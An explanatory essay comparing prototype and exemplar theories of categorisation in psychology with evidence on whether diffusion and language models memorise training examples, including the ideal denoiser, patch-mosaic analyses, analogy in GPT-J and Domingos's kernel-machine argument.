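# Do generative models learn abstract prototypes or store retrievable exemplars?

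## Prototypes, exemplars and how generative models are trained

In cognitive psychology, a concept is what a person keeps in memory that lets them treat different things as the same kind of thing, such as a poodle and a wolfhound as dogs. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about the form this memory takes. In prototype theories, people condense the members of a category into a single summary, usually an average, and judge new items by how similar they are to it. In exemplar theories, people remember the individual members they have met (the exemplars) and judge new items by how similar they are to all of them.

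Machine learning researchers now ask a similar question about generative models, which are programs that learn from large collections of existing images or text and produce new ones. Most of this work is on diffusion models, which make images, and language models, which make text. When a diffusion model produces a picture of a lighthouse, it could be relying on something like a general idea of a lighthouse, or on particular photographs in its training data. The answer matters to artists and publishers because a model that holds copies of their work raises different legal questions from one that has learned the work's general look.

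Psychologists studied the distinction between prototypes and exemplars before machine learning researchers did. They expressed it in two exact formulas and warned that one kind of memory can easily be mistaken for the other.

### Dot patterns and typical birds

Early laboratory work on concepts assumed that categories have definitions. Experimenters asked people to discover a rule such as "all red triangles", which every item either satisfied or failed. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele studied looser categories. They started with a few prototype patterns of dots, such as a triangle, and made training items by shifting every dot at random. Participants learned to sort these distorted patterns into groups without seeing the prototypes. Posner and Keele then tested them on old distortions, new distortions and the prototypes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people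 classified the unseen prototypes better than new distortions, and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had trained on.

Psychologists call this a prototype effect, meaning that people easily recognise or produce the central member of a category even if they have never seen it. The natural explanation is that the participants had averaged the patterns, and Posner and Keele concluded that people abstract the prototype from stored instances very efficiently. But in their abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, they wrote that they could not tell whether the abstraction happened during learning or only when the prototype first appeared at the test.

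Later experiments seemed to strengthen the case for a stored average. When psychologists put several days between learning and testing, accuracy dropped more on the training patterns than on the prototypes. It looked as if people had a memory of specific patterns, which faded quickly, and a separate memory of the prototype, which lasted.

In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues extended the idea from dot patterns to everyday categories. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. When listing furniture, they name chairs far more often than bookshelves, and they confirm that an item belongs to a category faster when it is typical. They also generalize more readily from typical items. If told that robins have a certain blood chemistry, people are more likely to extend the claim to all birds than if told the same about penguins.

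A robin is a typical bird but hardly an average one, so the prototype of a bird must be something like a list of common features (small, flies, sings) rather than an arithmetic mean of all birds. People even rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one, though both meet the strict definition of a triangle. People can therefore judge some members of a category more typical than others even when they know an exact rule for membership, which makes typicality ratings a shaky guide to what they have stored.

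### The exemplar reply

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people can classify a new item without using an average of the category's members. The new item (the "probe") acts as a cue that retrieves similar items from memory, and the person answers with the category those items came from. Medin and Schaffer claimed that knowledge about the category as a whole plays no separate part in the judgement, though they did not deny that people have such knowledge.

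They measured resemblance by comparing two items one dimension at a time, giving each mismatch a value between 0 and 1 (lower for a more striking difference), and multiplying the values together. A shop mannequin matches a human being in shape, size and clothing, but it is lifeless, and that one value near zero makes the whole product small. A theory that adds up points of resemblance has more trouble keeping mannequins out of the category of human beings.

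Multiplication also gives disproportionate weight to close neighbours. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.5, an item with one neighbour that differs on one feature and another that differs on three has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An item with two neighbours that each differ on two features has a total of only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, although the average number of differences is the same.

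Medin and Schaffer tested context theory against models that add up evidence feature by feature, including the standard prototype model. In those models, only an item's distance from the centre of its category matters, so a close neighbour makes no difference. Context theory predicts that an item with a near-twin in its own category will be easier to learn than an equally central item without one. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, context theory explained people's behaviour better.

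### The two models as formulas

Robert Nosofsky generalised context theory in the 1980s so that it could handle dimensions that vary continuously, such as size or brightness. Both sides of the debate have since used the same measure of similarity, which falls off exponentially with distance:

$$s(x, y) = e^{-c \cdot d(x, y)}$$

$d$ is the distance between two items, and $c$ is a sensitivity parameter. A larger $c$ makes similarity drop faster with distance. The full models also weight each dimension when computing distance, to represent a person attending more to colour than to size, for example. Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule follows because the exponential of a sum of differences is the product of the separate exponentials.

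The prototype model compares the probe $x$ with the mean $m$ of each category:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{s(x, m_A)}{\sum_K s(x, m_K)}$$

Nosofsky's generalized context model compares the probe with every stored member, adds up the similarities for category A, and divides by the total for all categories:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x, a)}{\sum_K \sum_{k \in K} s(x, k)}$$

Suppose items vary on one dimension and $c = 1$. Category A has members 1, 2 and 9, category B has members 5, 6 and 7, and the probe is 9. The category means are 4 and 6.

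| Model | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Probability of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ | $e^{-3} = 0.0498$ | 12% |
| Exemplar | $e^{-8} + e^{-7} + e^{0} = 1.0012$ | $e^{-4} + e^{-3} + e^{-2} = 0.2034$ | 83% |

The probe is a member of A, though an odd one. Averaging discards that fact, and since 9 is closer to B's mean than to A's, the prototype model puts it in B. In the exemplar model, the stored 9 matches the probe perfectly and provides almost all the evidence for A. The two theories' predictions differ most clearly on exceptions like this one. They nearly always agree on ordinary members near the middle of a well-separated category, so experiments that use only such items do very little to distinguish the theories.

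### Why recognising an unseen prototype proves so little

Suppose a category of patterns with four on-or-off features has 1111 as its central pattern. A person studies the four patterns that differ from it on one feature (0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) but never sees 1111 itself. Suppose also that they store only these four patterns, that each mismatched feature halves the similarity between two patterns, and that a pattern feels familiar in proportion to its summed similarity to the stored patterns.

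The unseen centre differs from each stored pattern on one feature, so its total is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A studied pattern matches itself perfectly and differs from each of the other three on two features, for a total of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. A new pattern further out, such as 0011, gets 1.25. The unseen centre is therefore the most familiar pattern, even though no prototype is stored.

If memory is sharper and a mismatch contributes only 0.2, the order reverses, with the studied patterns scoring 1.12 and the centre 0.8. Medin and Schaffer treated forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness that raises these mismatch values, which lets the exemplar model produce the forgetting results that had looked like proof of two memories. When they raised all the values in one of their examples from 0.10 to 0.40, predicted accuracy fell from 91% to 63% on a trained pattern, but only from 91% to 69% on an untrained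 one. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky (1988) applied summed similarity to recognition memory and also explored it as an account of typicality ratings. On that view, a robin seems typical because it resembles many remembered birds.

The psychologist Douglas Hintzman made the same point with a simulation. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes MINERVA 2, a program that stores a separate record of every experience and never averages them in advance. Each record was a string of 23 values, 10 for a category's name and 13 for a pattern. Hintzman generated prototypes at random, made distorted versions by reversing 4 of the 13 pattern values, and stored only the distortions. Given a cue, the program activates each record according to the cube of its similarity to the cue and returns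 the sum of all the records, weighted by activation.

When Hintzman cued the memory with a category name, it returned a pattern close to the prototype. The correlation between the returned pattern and the true prototype averaged 0.62 for a category with three stored members, 0.73 with six and 0.79 with nine. In a typical nine-member case, the returned pattern had only one value of the wrong sign, compared with four in each stored record. The averaging took place at retrieval, the possibility Posner and Keele had left open.

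MINERVA 2 also undercuts a finding that had seemed to favour abstraction. Posner and Keele reported that people who trained on more varied patterns did better on highly distorted new ones. Hintzman pointed out that experimenters had trained both groups to the same accuracy, so the people with harder, more varied patterns had more practice. Donald Homa and Joan Cultice published data in 1984 from training with equal numbers of trials, and people who trained on mild distortions did better. Other experiments found the opposite, so the question is still unsettled.

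So a prototype effect does not show whether anyone stored a prototype, because prototype and exemplar models predict the effect equally well.

### Smith and Minda against Nosofsky and Zaki

By the 1990s, exemplar models were generally outperforming prototype models. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that the usual experiments favoured exemplar models. These experiments had about four items per category, the categories were hard to tell apart, and psychologists compared the models only after long training, when people could easily have memorised the items.

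J. David Smith and John Paul Minda tracked category learning over time in four experiments. In the first, 32 students sorted the same 14 nonsense words in 28 successive rounds. The words were variations on made-up prototypes such as *gafuzi* and *wysero*, with seven in each category. In one version of the task, each category included an exception that shared five of its six letters with the rival prototype. Smith and Minda fitted the prototype and exemplar models to each student separately, because averaging across people can hide those who rely on prototypes. Across the four experiments, the exemplar model fitted better from the start when categories were small and poorly separated. When categories were larger and better separated, the prototype model fitted much better early on, and its advantage shrank slowly. Smith and Minda concluded that people begin with prototypes and move towards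 memorised exemplars.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki answered in 2002, in *Exemplar and Prototype Models Revisited*. Their main objection concerned the step from evidence to response. The formulas above assume that a person with 83% of the evidence for A says "A" 83% of the time, but many people just pick the stronger side. To allow for this, one can raise each category's total similarity to a power $\gamma$ before dividing:

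$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{S_A^{\gamma}}{\sum_K S_K^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma$ above 1, responses become more decisive. In the worked example, $\gamma = 2$ lifts the exemplar model's answer from 83% to 96%. In the prototype model the extra parameter is redundant, since raising $e^{-cd}$ to the power $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying $c$ by $\gamma$. The prototype model therefore already had a flexibility that the exemplar model lacked in Smith and Minda's comparison. Once Nosofsky and Zaki added $\gamma$, the exemplar model accounted for Smith and Minda's results. It also predicted responses to new items, which the earlier designs had not tested, better than the prototype model did.

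The reply is convincing on the narrow question. But an exemplar model with adjustable decisiveness can imitate more kinds of behaviour, so its good fit to any one set of responses is weaker evidence about what is in memory.

### Where the human debate stands

Smith has continued to argue that no single system is enough. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, review experiments with animals, including macaques that learned families of dot-based shapes. In such a task, an exemplar model can predict only a limited rate of acceptance for the prototype, because even the central pattern cannot lie close to every scattered member. But the macaques accepted the prototype almost every time. The exemplar model's predictions were off by about 10 percentage points over much of the range, while the prototype model fitted closely.

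Macaques had serious trouble learning exceptions. One kept sorting four exceptional shapes by appearance over 60,000 trials, about 15,000 of which used those shapes. Two of the three macaques did eventually learn the exceptions, and people and pigeons in a similar task showed the same early errors and later memorisation. A learner with only a prototype could not have learned the exceptions. The review concludes that a full account needs exemplars, prototypes and explicit rules.

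Brain imaging provides another kind of evidence. Bowman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned 29 people as they learned two species of cartoon animal, "Febbles" and "Badoons", that varied on eight features. The team designed the training to encourage both kinds of memory. Every training animal was fairly close to its species' prototype, which favours averaging, and people studied labelled examples passively, which favours remembering individual animals. For each test item, the team calculated how strongly the stored representation should respond under the prototype model and under the exemplar model, then looked for brain regions whose activity tracked these predictions.

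In the tests during learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and anterior hippocampus followed the prototype model, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained. Behaviour changed similarly. During learning, people were more accurate on old animals (83%) than on new ones equally far from the prototype (77%), an advantage the prototype model cannot produce. By the final test, this gap was no longer reliable.

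This order is nearly the reverse of what Smith and Minda found. The most likely reason is that the materials differed. Bowman and colleagues' categories had no exceptions, so continuing to memorise examples brought no benefit, whereas Smith and Minda's students saw the same 14 words repeatedly, and some of those words broke the pattern. People also seem to average examples without being asked. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, 71 participants trained to remember particular pairings of animals with scenes, yet the prototype model best fitted 41 of them and the exemplar model only 14.

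Nosofsky's recent work uses real categories. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories* describes a set of 360 rock photographs that he and his colleagues assembled, with 12 images for each of 30 types such as granite, marble and obsidian. In 2018 Nosofsky, Craig Sanders and Mark McDaniel reported that a simple exemplar model predicted which rock types novices would learn well and which they would confuse. Rock categories are not neatly structured, and this affects how best to teach them. In *Learning hierarchically organized science categories*, Nosofsky's group found support for the idea that teaching only the three broad classes (igneous, metamorphic, sedimentary) works best when each class forms a compact cluster. When the classes are scattered, it can help to teach the specific types at the same time.

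The evidence suggests that people use both exemplars and averages, in a balance that depends on the task. They rely more on exemplars when categories are scattered and have exceptions, and more on averages when categories are large and compact. Some models fall between the two, storing several partial averages per category.

### How diffusion models and language models are trained

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to an image from the training set and run a neural network, the denoiser, to estimate the clean image. They measure the squared error between the estimate and the original, then adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to shrink that error slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times, with both light and heavy noise. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, runs the denoiser, moves the picture part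 of the way towards the estimate, and repeats, usually for some tens of steps. A written prompt, converted into numbers, steers the estimate at each step. Early estimates are blurry because many different clean images could lie beneath a very noisy one, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how plausible each one is. Later estimates are sharper. A denoiser that minimised the training error exactly on a finite set of images could only reproduce those images.

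Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, and repeats this at each position across trillions of tokens. To generate text, the software runs the network on a prompt, picks a token (at random in proportion to the probabilities, or simply the most likely one), appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. After this initial training, developers train the model further on example conversations and human or automated ratings so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. The basic objective does not distinguish general regularities from the exact wording of one document, because learning a grammatical pattern and learning the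 next line of a particular poem both reduce the error.

Neither kind of model contains a list of training items as MINERVA 2 does. Each has a fixed number of weights, and every training step changes them, so researchers usually begin by studying what a model can output.

Memorisation is a model's ability to output a near-exact copy of a particular training item. "Near-exact" needs a threshold, such as a minimum number of identical tokens in a row or a maximum distance between two images, and a reported rate of memorisation is hard to interpret without one. Extraction is the recovery of training items from a model, by querying it or by using its weights. A model may have memorised a text that nobody has yet found the prompt to extract. A near-duplicate is a training item that is almost the same as another, such as a cropped copy of a photograph or a lightly edited news story. Near-duplicates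 make it harder to count how often an item appears in the training data, since a picture whose exact file appears once may also be present in hundreds of crops.

### From classifying items to generating them

Participants in the laboratory experiments responded with category labels. Someone who answered "A" might have consulted an average or a memory of item 9, so psychologists had to infer which from patterns of errors. A generative model produces a whole item, which researchers can compare directly with the training data. A long verbatim match is far stronger evidence of copying than any category label could be.

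The two formulas do not specify how to produce an item, but we can turn them into generators. If we treat the exemplar model's summed similarity as a probability distribution, we can sample from it by picking a stored member at random and shifting it by a random amount that averages $1/c$ in size. For category A in the worked example, this produces values scattered around 1, 2 and 9. The shifts average 1 when $c = 1$ and 0.1 when $c = 10$, so at $c = 10$ the generator nearly copies the stored members. The same method applied to the prototype model produces values clustered around 4, where category A has no members.

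Asked for a lighthouse, an image generator that only stored exemplars would return training images with a little noise added. One that only stored a prototype would return something like the pixel-by-pixel average of all lighthouses, which is a grey blur. Diffusion models can produce sharp images of lighthouses that differ from one another, so if they learn abstractions, these must be richer than an average. They must include which features go together and how each can vary while the picture remains a lighthouse. The prototype in the psychologists' formula is too simple to describe this, though it captures what people mean when they say that a model has learned "the general look" of something.

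In Hintzman's simulation, the same stored records produced a blend after one pass and a copy after several. When he cued the memory with a pattern, it returned a mixture of several category names. He then fed the result back in as a new cue, and after three or four rounds the memory settled on a virtually perfect copy of one stored name, usually the correct one. Diffusion models also generate by repeated correction, but the comparison is limited because a trained network has no separate records to settle on.

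In generative models, too, prototype effects do not establish that a system has learned an abstract prototype. Large language models reproduce human typicality ratings, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and rate a robin a better bird than a penguin. But a system could do the same by summing each bird's similarity to millions of stored sentences about birds. Novel output is also weak evidence of abstraction, since a system could assemble a new picture from pieces of stored ones. Copied output shows that a model can reproduce those items, but not how it handles the rest of its training data.

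## The case that generative models store their training examples

The argument that generative models store examples can start from the training objective as well as from copied outputs. The denoiser with the lowest possible training error on a finite set of images is an exemplar model, almost the same one that Nosofsky fitted to human judgements. Real networks do not reach that minimum, and people disagree about how much of this applies to them.

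### The ideal denoiser is an exemplar model

Take a training set of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each written as a list of pixel values. Suppose that one of them, plus Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the noisy image $y$. Any of the $n$ images could be the original, though some would have needed much larger errors than others to end up as $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y$ came from $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$. The best estimate is the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities:

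$$D(y, \sigma) = \frac{\sum_i x_i \, e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

This is the ideal denoiser. Replacing each $x_i$ in the numerator with 1 if it belongs to category A and 0 if it does not gives the formula in Nosofsky's generalized context model for the probability of answering "A". Similarity here decays exponentially with the square of the distance, a variant that psychologists also use. The noise level takes the place of the sensitivity parameter ($c = 1/2\sigma^2$), so less noise means a sharper distinction between near and distant neighbours. The denoiser's output is a blend of the stored items, as in Hintzman's MINERVA 2.

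Suppose each "image" is a single number, the training set contains only 0 and 10, and the noisy input is 4. With $\sigma = 5$, the similarities are $e^{-16/50} = 0.73$ to 0 and $e^{-36/50} = 0.49$ to 10. The weights are therefore 60% and 40%, and the estimate is about 4.0, a blend of the two training points. With $\sigma = 1$, the similarities are $e^{-8}$ and $e^{-18}$, so 0 gets 99.995% of the weight and the estimate is about 0.0005, which is almost exactly a stored point. At very high noise, the two weights become nearly equal and the estimate approaches 5, the mean of the training set, so the ideal denoiser can produce a prototype even though it stores only the examples.

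Each step of generation moves the current value towards the estimate in proportion to the noise removed. If we start from 4 and lower the noise from 5 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, this happens:

| Noise level | Current value | Weight on 0 | Weight on 10 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 60% | 40% | 4.01 |
| 3 | 4.01 | 75% | 25% | 2.49 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 98% | 2% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |

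The last step lands on 0, a training point. A start above 5 would have ended at 10. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the process as positive feedback. As the current image gets closer to a training image, that training image gets more weight and pulls harder, which brings the current image closer still. Before long, a single training image has all the weight.

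A generator that used the ideal denoiser could therefore output only its training set. Real diffusion models mostly output new pictures, so Kamb and Ganguli reason that their originality must come from failing to learn the ideal denoiser. They wanted to know how a network could fail at this and still produce sensible pictures.

### Retrieving patches in place of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. This design constrains the network in two ways. Its estimate for a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it (locality), and it does the same calculation at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). They worked out which denoiser has the lowest error among all those that obey both constraints.

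Equivariance alone changes little. The formula stays the same, but the stored set grows to include every shifted copy of every training image, so the generator can output only those copies.

Locality changes much more. To estimate a pixel, the formula compares the window around it with the window at the same position in every training image, then averages the central pixels of those training windows, weighted by similarity. Distant pixels have windows that do not overlap, so one corner of the picture can come to match one training photograph while the opposite corner comes to match another.

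With both constraints, each window can match a patch from any position in any training image. If $y_p$ is the window around pixel $p$ of the noisy image, $q$ runs over every patch of that size in the training set, and $q_0$ is the central pixel of $q$, then the estimate for pixel $p$ is

$$D_p(y, \sigma) = \frac{\sum_q q_0 \, e^{-\|y_p - q\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_q e^{-\|y_p - q\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

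This is the ideal denoiser with patches as the exemplars, and the feedback now operates separately in each neighbourhood. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, every pixel becomes equal to the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 × 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images, but the patch formula can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 block around it, such as stripes two pixels wide. The number of these pictures grows exponentially with image size. A model that stores very few examples can therefore produce many different images.

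### Testing the patch formula on real networks

Because the formula can produce so many pictures, it has to be tested on individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli trained two standard convolutional designs, a U-Net and a ResNet, on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA). They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They tuned only the size of the window at each stage of generation, calibrating it to the trained networks. The window starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels near the end. They also adjusted the formula to match edge patches only with other edge patches, because most networks pad the border of the image with zeros, which provides some information about position there.

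The formula's pictures closely resembled the networks'. In the headline results, the median $r^2$ for the best-predicted network on each dataset was about 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The detailed results for individual designs range from 0.89 to 0.96. The whole-image formula did far worse.

The networks' mistakes are especially good evidence. Networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the patch formula produced the same garments from the same noise. Late in generation, the windows are so small that one part of a picture develops into a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere. A formula made only of training patches would be unlikely to reproduce such errors unless the networks were doing something very close to it.

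Faces were an exception. The U-Net's faces better matched the version in which patches keep their original position (median $r^2$ about 0.90). This makes sense because eyes and mouths appear in roughly the same place in every photograph in the set.

Many image generators also use self-attention layers, which let every part of the picture influence every other part and so break the locality assumption. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ over 100 images fell to about 0.77, though the whole-image formula reached only 0.48. In the most common case, the network seemed to turn the mosaic of patches into a coherent object by smoothing the background and making the foreground stand out. So attention adds something that retrieving patches does not explain. Their datasets were also small and simple, so these networks differ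 considerably from the systems people use to make pictures from written prompts.

The patch formula can also generate images without a trained network. In *NIFTY*, Chatillon, Rabin and Tschumperlé (2025) used a version of it to generate new textures from patches of a single reference image. To save time, they used only the few most similar patches at each step. Starting from the same noise, their program and a small U-Net trained on the reference image produced similar pictures. A fuller version of the program, which works from coarse to fine detail, took 0.7 seconds per image and came closer to the reference than the U-Net on all three of their measures. The U-Net needed 600 seconds of training. Textures are the easiest case for this approach because they consist of repeated local detail.

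Individual training patches matter less at the beginning of generation. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) studied how distant pixels become related as noise turns into a picture. In a toy dataset and in MNIST, the early growth of these relationships followed a simple equation like the one for Brownian motion, in which the training data appears only through a few numbers. They distinguish this from a later "snapping" stage, when samples approach their nearest equivalents in the training data. The exemplar description therefore seems most informative about the later stage.

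### Analogy in place of rules

In the best-known exemplar theory of language, *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) argued that children learn to talk without storing any rules or prototypes. On this view, a speaker who needs a form they have never heard creates it on the spot by analogy with many remembered examples, giving more weight to those that are more similar to the target in ways that matter for the task.

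Ambridge argues that nobody can draw the boundaries of the supposed abstractions correctly. A definition of "table" has to include pool tables and data tables but exclude chairs. A past-tense rule has to allow "netted" and the unchanged "bet" but not "setted". He also argues that people's preferences reflect individual examples, even where an abstraction would treat all cases alike. For instance, many people think the past tense of the made-up verb "spling" should be "splang", presumably because of "sing" and "ring". Ambridge gave up the radical version of his view after other researchers replied to it. In *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), he accepts that speakers re-represent stored examples at several levels of abstraction.

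Whether language models work by analogy is a separate question, and regular grammar can't settle it because rules and analogies produce the same forms there. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how English adjectives become nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*, a choice that is regular for some adjectives and variable for others. Adjectives ending in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (availability) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (selfishness), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either.

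The team tested GPT-J, a language model with about 6 billion weights. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could fit two psychological models to the same words that GPT-J had trained on. One model learns rules with reliability scores and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other, Nosofsky's generalized context model, here picks the ending with the greatest total similarity. For each of the four adjective endings, the team generated 50 made-up adjectives, such as "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They then recorded which noun GPT-J rated as more probable across 12 prompts.

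For *-able* and *-ish*, both psychological models matched GPT-J equally often (89% and 99.7%). For the erratic endings, the results depended on whether a model counted each distinct word once or counted every occurrence of it in the training text:

| Ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, every occurrence | Exemplars, distinct words | Exemplars, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
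| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The made-up word "pepulative" shows why counting occurrences matters. Most adjectives in *-lative* take *-ity*, and both rule models predicted that ending. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The exemplar model that counts occurrences predicted *-ness*, as did GPT-J.

The exemplar model's lead is small. For *-ive*, it was not significantly better than the rule model that also counts occurrences, and random guessing would match GPT-J half the time. The exemplar model that counts distinct words did worse than both rule models. These results favour analogy, but they are too weak to support the paper's claim that its findings "refute" the use of rules.

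Their other evidence comes from nouns in GPT-J's training data. If the model used a rule to produce nouns in *-ishness*, its preference for the correct form should not depend on how often that noun appeared in training. In every class, including the most regular ones, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred 10 times or fewer. This is a problem for any rule that ignores individual words. But the result does not require stored exemplars, since a network that learns by small updates will fit common words better because it receives more updates on them.

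Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the nouns. The exemplar model that counts distinct words matched their choices best, at 76% for *-ive* and 64% for *-ous*. GPT-4, a much stronger model than GPT-J, matched only 44% and 40%. People seem to generalise over the different words they know, whereas the language models were affected by how often each word appeared, so by this measure the models depended more on individual occurrences than people did.

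### A language model with a real list

Some language models do look up stored examples. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a trained language model and ran it once over a large body of text. At every position they saved the network's internal representation of the preceding text (a list of 1,024 numbers) together with the word that came next. When the model has to predict a word, the system finds the 1,024 saved contexts closest to the current one and computes

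$$p(w \mid x) \propto \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation of the current text, $k_i$ is a saved representation, $w_i$ is the word that followed it, and $d$ is the squared distance. This is the exemplar formula, with each possible next word as a category. The system then blends the result with the network's prediction. On a standard Wikipedia benchmark, the best blend gave the prediction from the list a weight of 25%.

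The list improved predictions even when it held only text that the network had trained on. Khandelwal's team found that it lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, from 18.65 to 16.12 on the Wikipedia benchmark. In another experiment, a network trained on 100 million tokens scored 13.73 with a list built from about 3 billion tokens, while the same network design trained on all 3 billion scored 15.17 without a list. The list helped most with rare facts and names. After a sentence about an opera singer that ended with "Bizet's", the network gave "Carmen" a probability of 17% and the list gave it 62%.

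These results show that exemplar retrieval works well for language. They also weaken the idea that an ordinary network already does this internally, because a network that had fully stored its training text would gain little from being able to look it up. Khandelwal and colleagues also tested this by training a network until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly, then blending it with the original network. Perplexity improved by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the list. Memorising the text in the weights had made the network's measure of which contexts are similar less useful for new text.

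### Gradient descent as a kernel machine

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that ordinary networks contain their training examples, though not as a list. A kernel machine stores training examples and predicts by comparing a new input with each of them, using a similarity function called a kernel. Exemplar models in psychology are closely related to kernel machines.

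His argument starts from what happens in one training step. When gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights to suit a training example $x_i$, the output for every other input $x$ changes too. The size of this change depends on the error on $x_i$ and on how similarly the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. The second quantity is the dot product of two gradients, $\nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)$, where each gradient lists how much an output would change if each weight changed slightly. Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives

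$$y(x) = y_0(x) + \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i) \, dt$$

where $y_0$ is the output before training, $K$ is what he calls the path kernel, and $a_i$ reflects the average error on example $i$ during training.

A model with one weight, $y = wx$, starts at $w = 0$ and trains on a single example, input 2 with correct output 6. Its first output is 0, so the error is 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $w$ by 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.2, which raises the output for a new input of 3 from 0 to 3.6. This increase is the learning rate times the error times the similarity 2 × 3. The next steps add 2.16, then about 1.30, and so on, and the output approaches 9. The model's answer for 3 is therefore the sum of what the training example added at each step.

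Domingos concludes from this result that a network's weights are "a superposition of the training examples". He also doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of its data. In his account, the features are the gradients of a function the designer chose in advance, and training only selects among them.

The theorem holds exactly only when the training steps are infinitely small. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extends it to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the sum of the squared step sizes. Domingos covers training on random subsets of the data but does not prove the theorem for other variants of gradient descent.

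### A network has no list to consult

A common objection is that an ordinary network does not look anything up when it runs. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, the patch formula sums over about 51 million patches for every pixel at every step. A small convolutional network produces nearly the same picture with a fixed and much smaller amount of computation, so it cannot be computing that sum.

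Domingos replies that the weights store all the examples together and match them with the input simultaneously, so neither storage nor matching time grows with the number of examples. On this view, an exemplar theory is a claim about what determines the output, and a list of examples is only one way to implement it.

The reply works for behaviour, but the one-weight model shows that it implies little about storage. After training, that model consists of the number 3. Training on input 1 with output 3, or on input 5 with output 15, would have produced the same number, so nobody could recover the example from the weight. Most people would also say that the model had learned a rule, which is to triple its input. Both that description and the theorem are true of this model. Larger networks have far more room to keep individual examples, but the theorem does not prove that they do. *Abstraction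 via exemplars?* (Misra and Kim, 2023) describes language models as holding a summarised form of their training examples.

### The kernel depends on the whole course of training

In the psychologists' models, similarity is a simple function of distance with a few adjustable settings. But the path kernel depends on every value the weights took during training, which the finished network no longer contains. The coefficients $a_i$ also vary with the new input $x$, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient for each example. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence on $x$ hard to interpret, and note that the network's rate of change at each moment of training, rather than the finished network, is exactly a kernel machine.

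Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients vary but argues that they still play a similar role, since examples that affected the error more during training get more weight. He also shows that moving the errors into the kernel makes every coefficient equal to −1. This simplifies the formula, but the new kernel then depends on how wrong the model was as well as on similarity.

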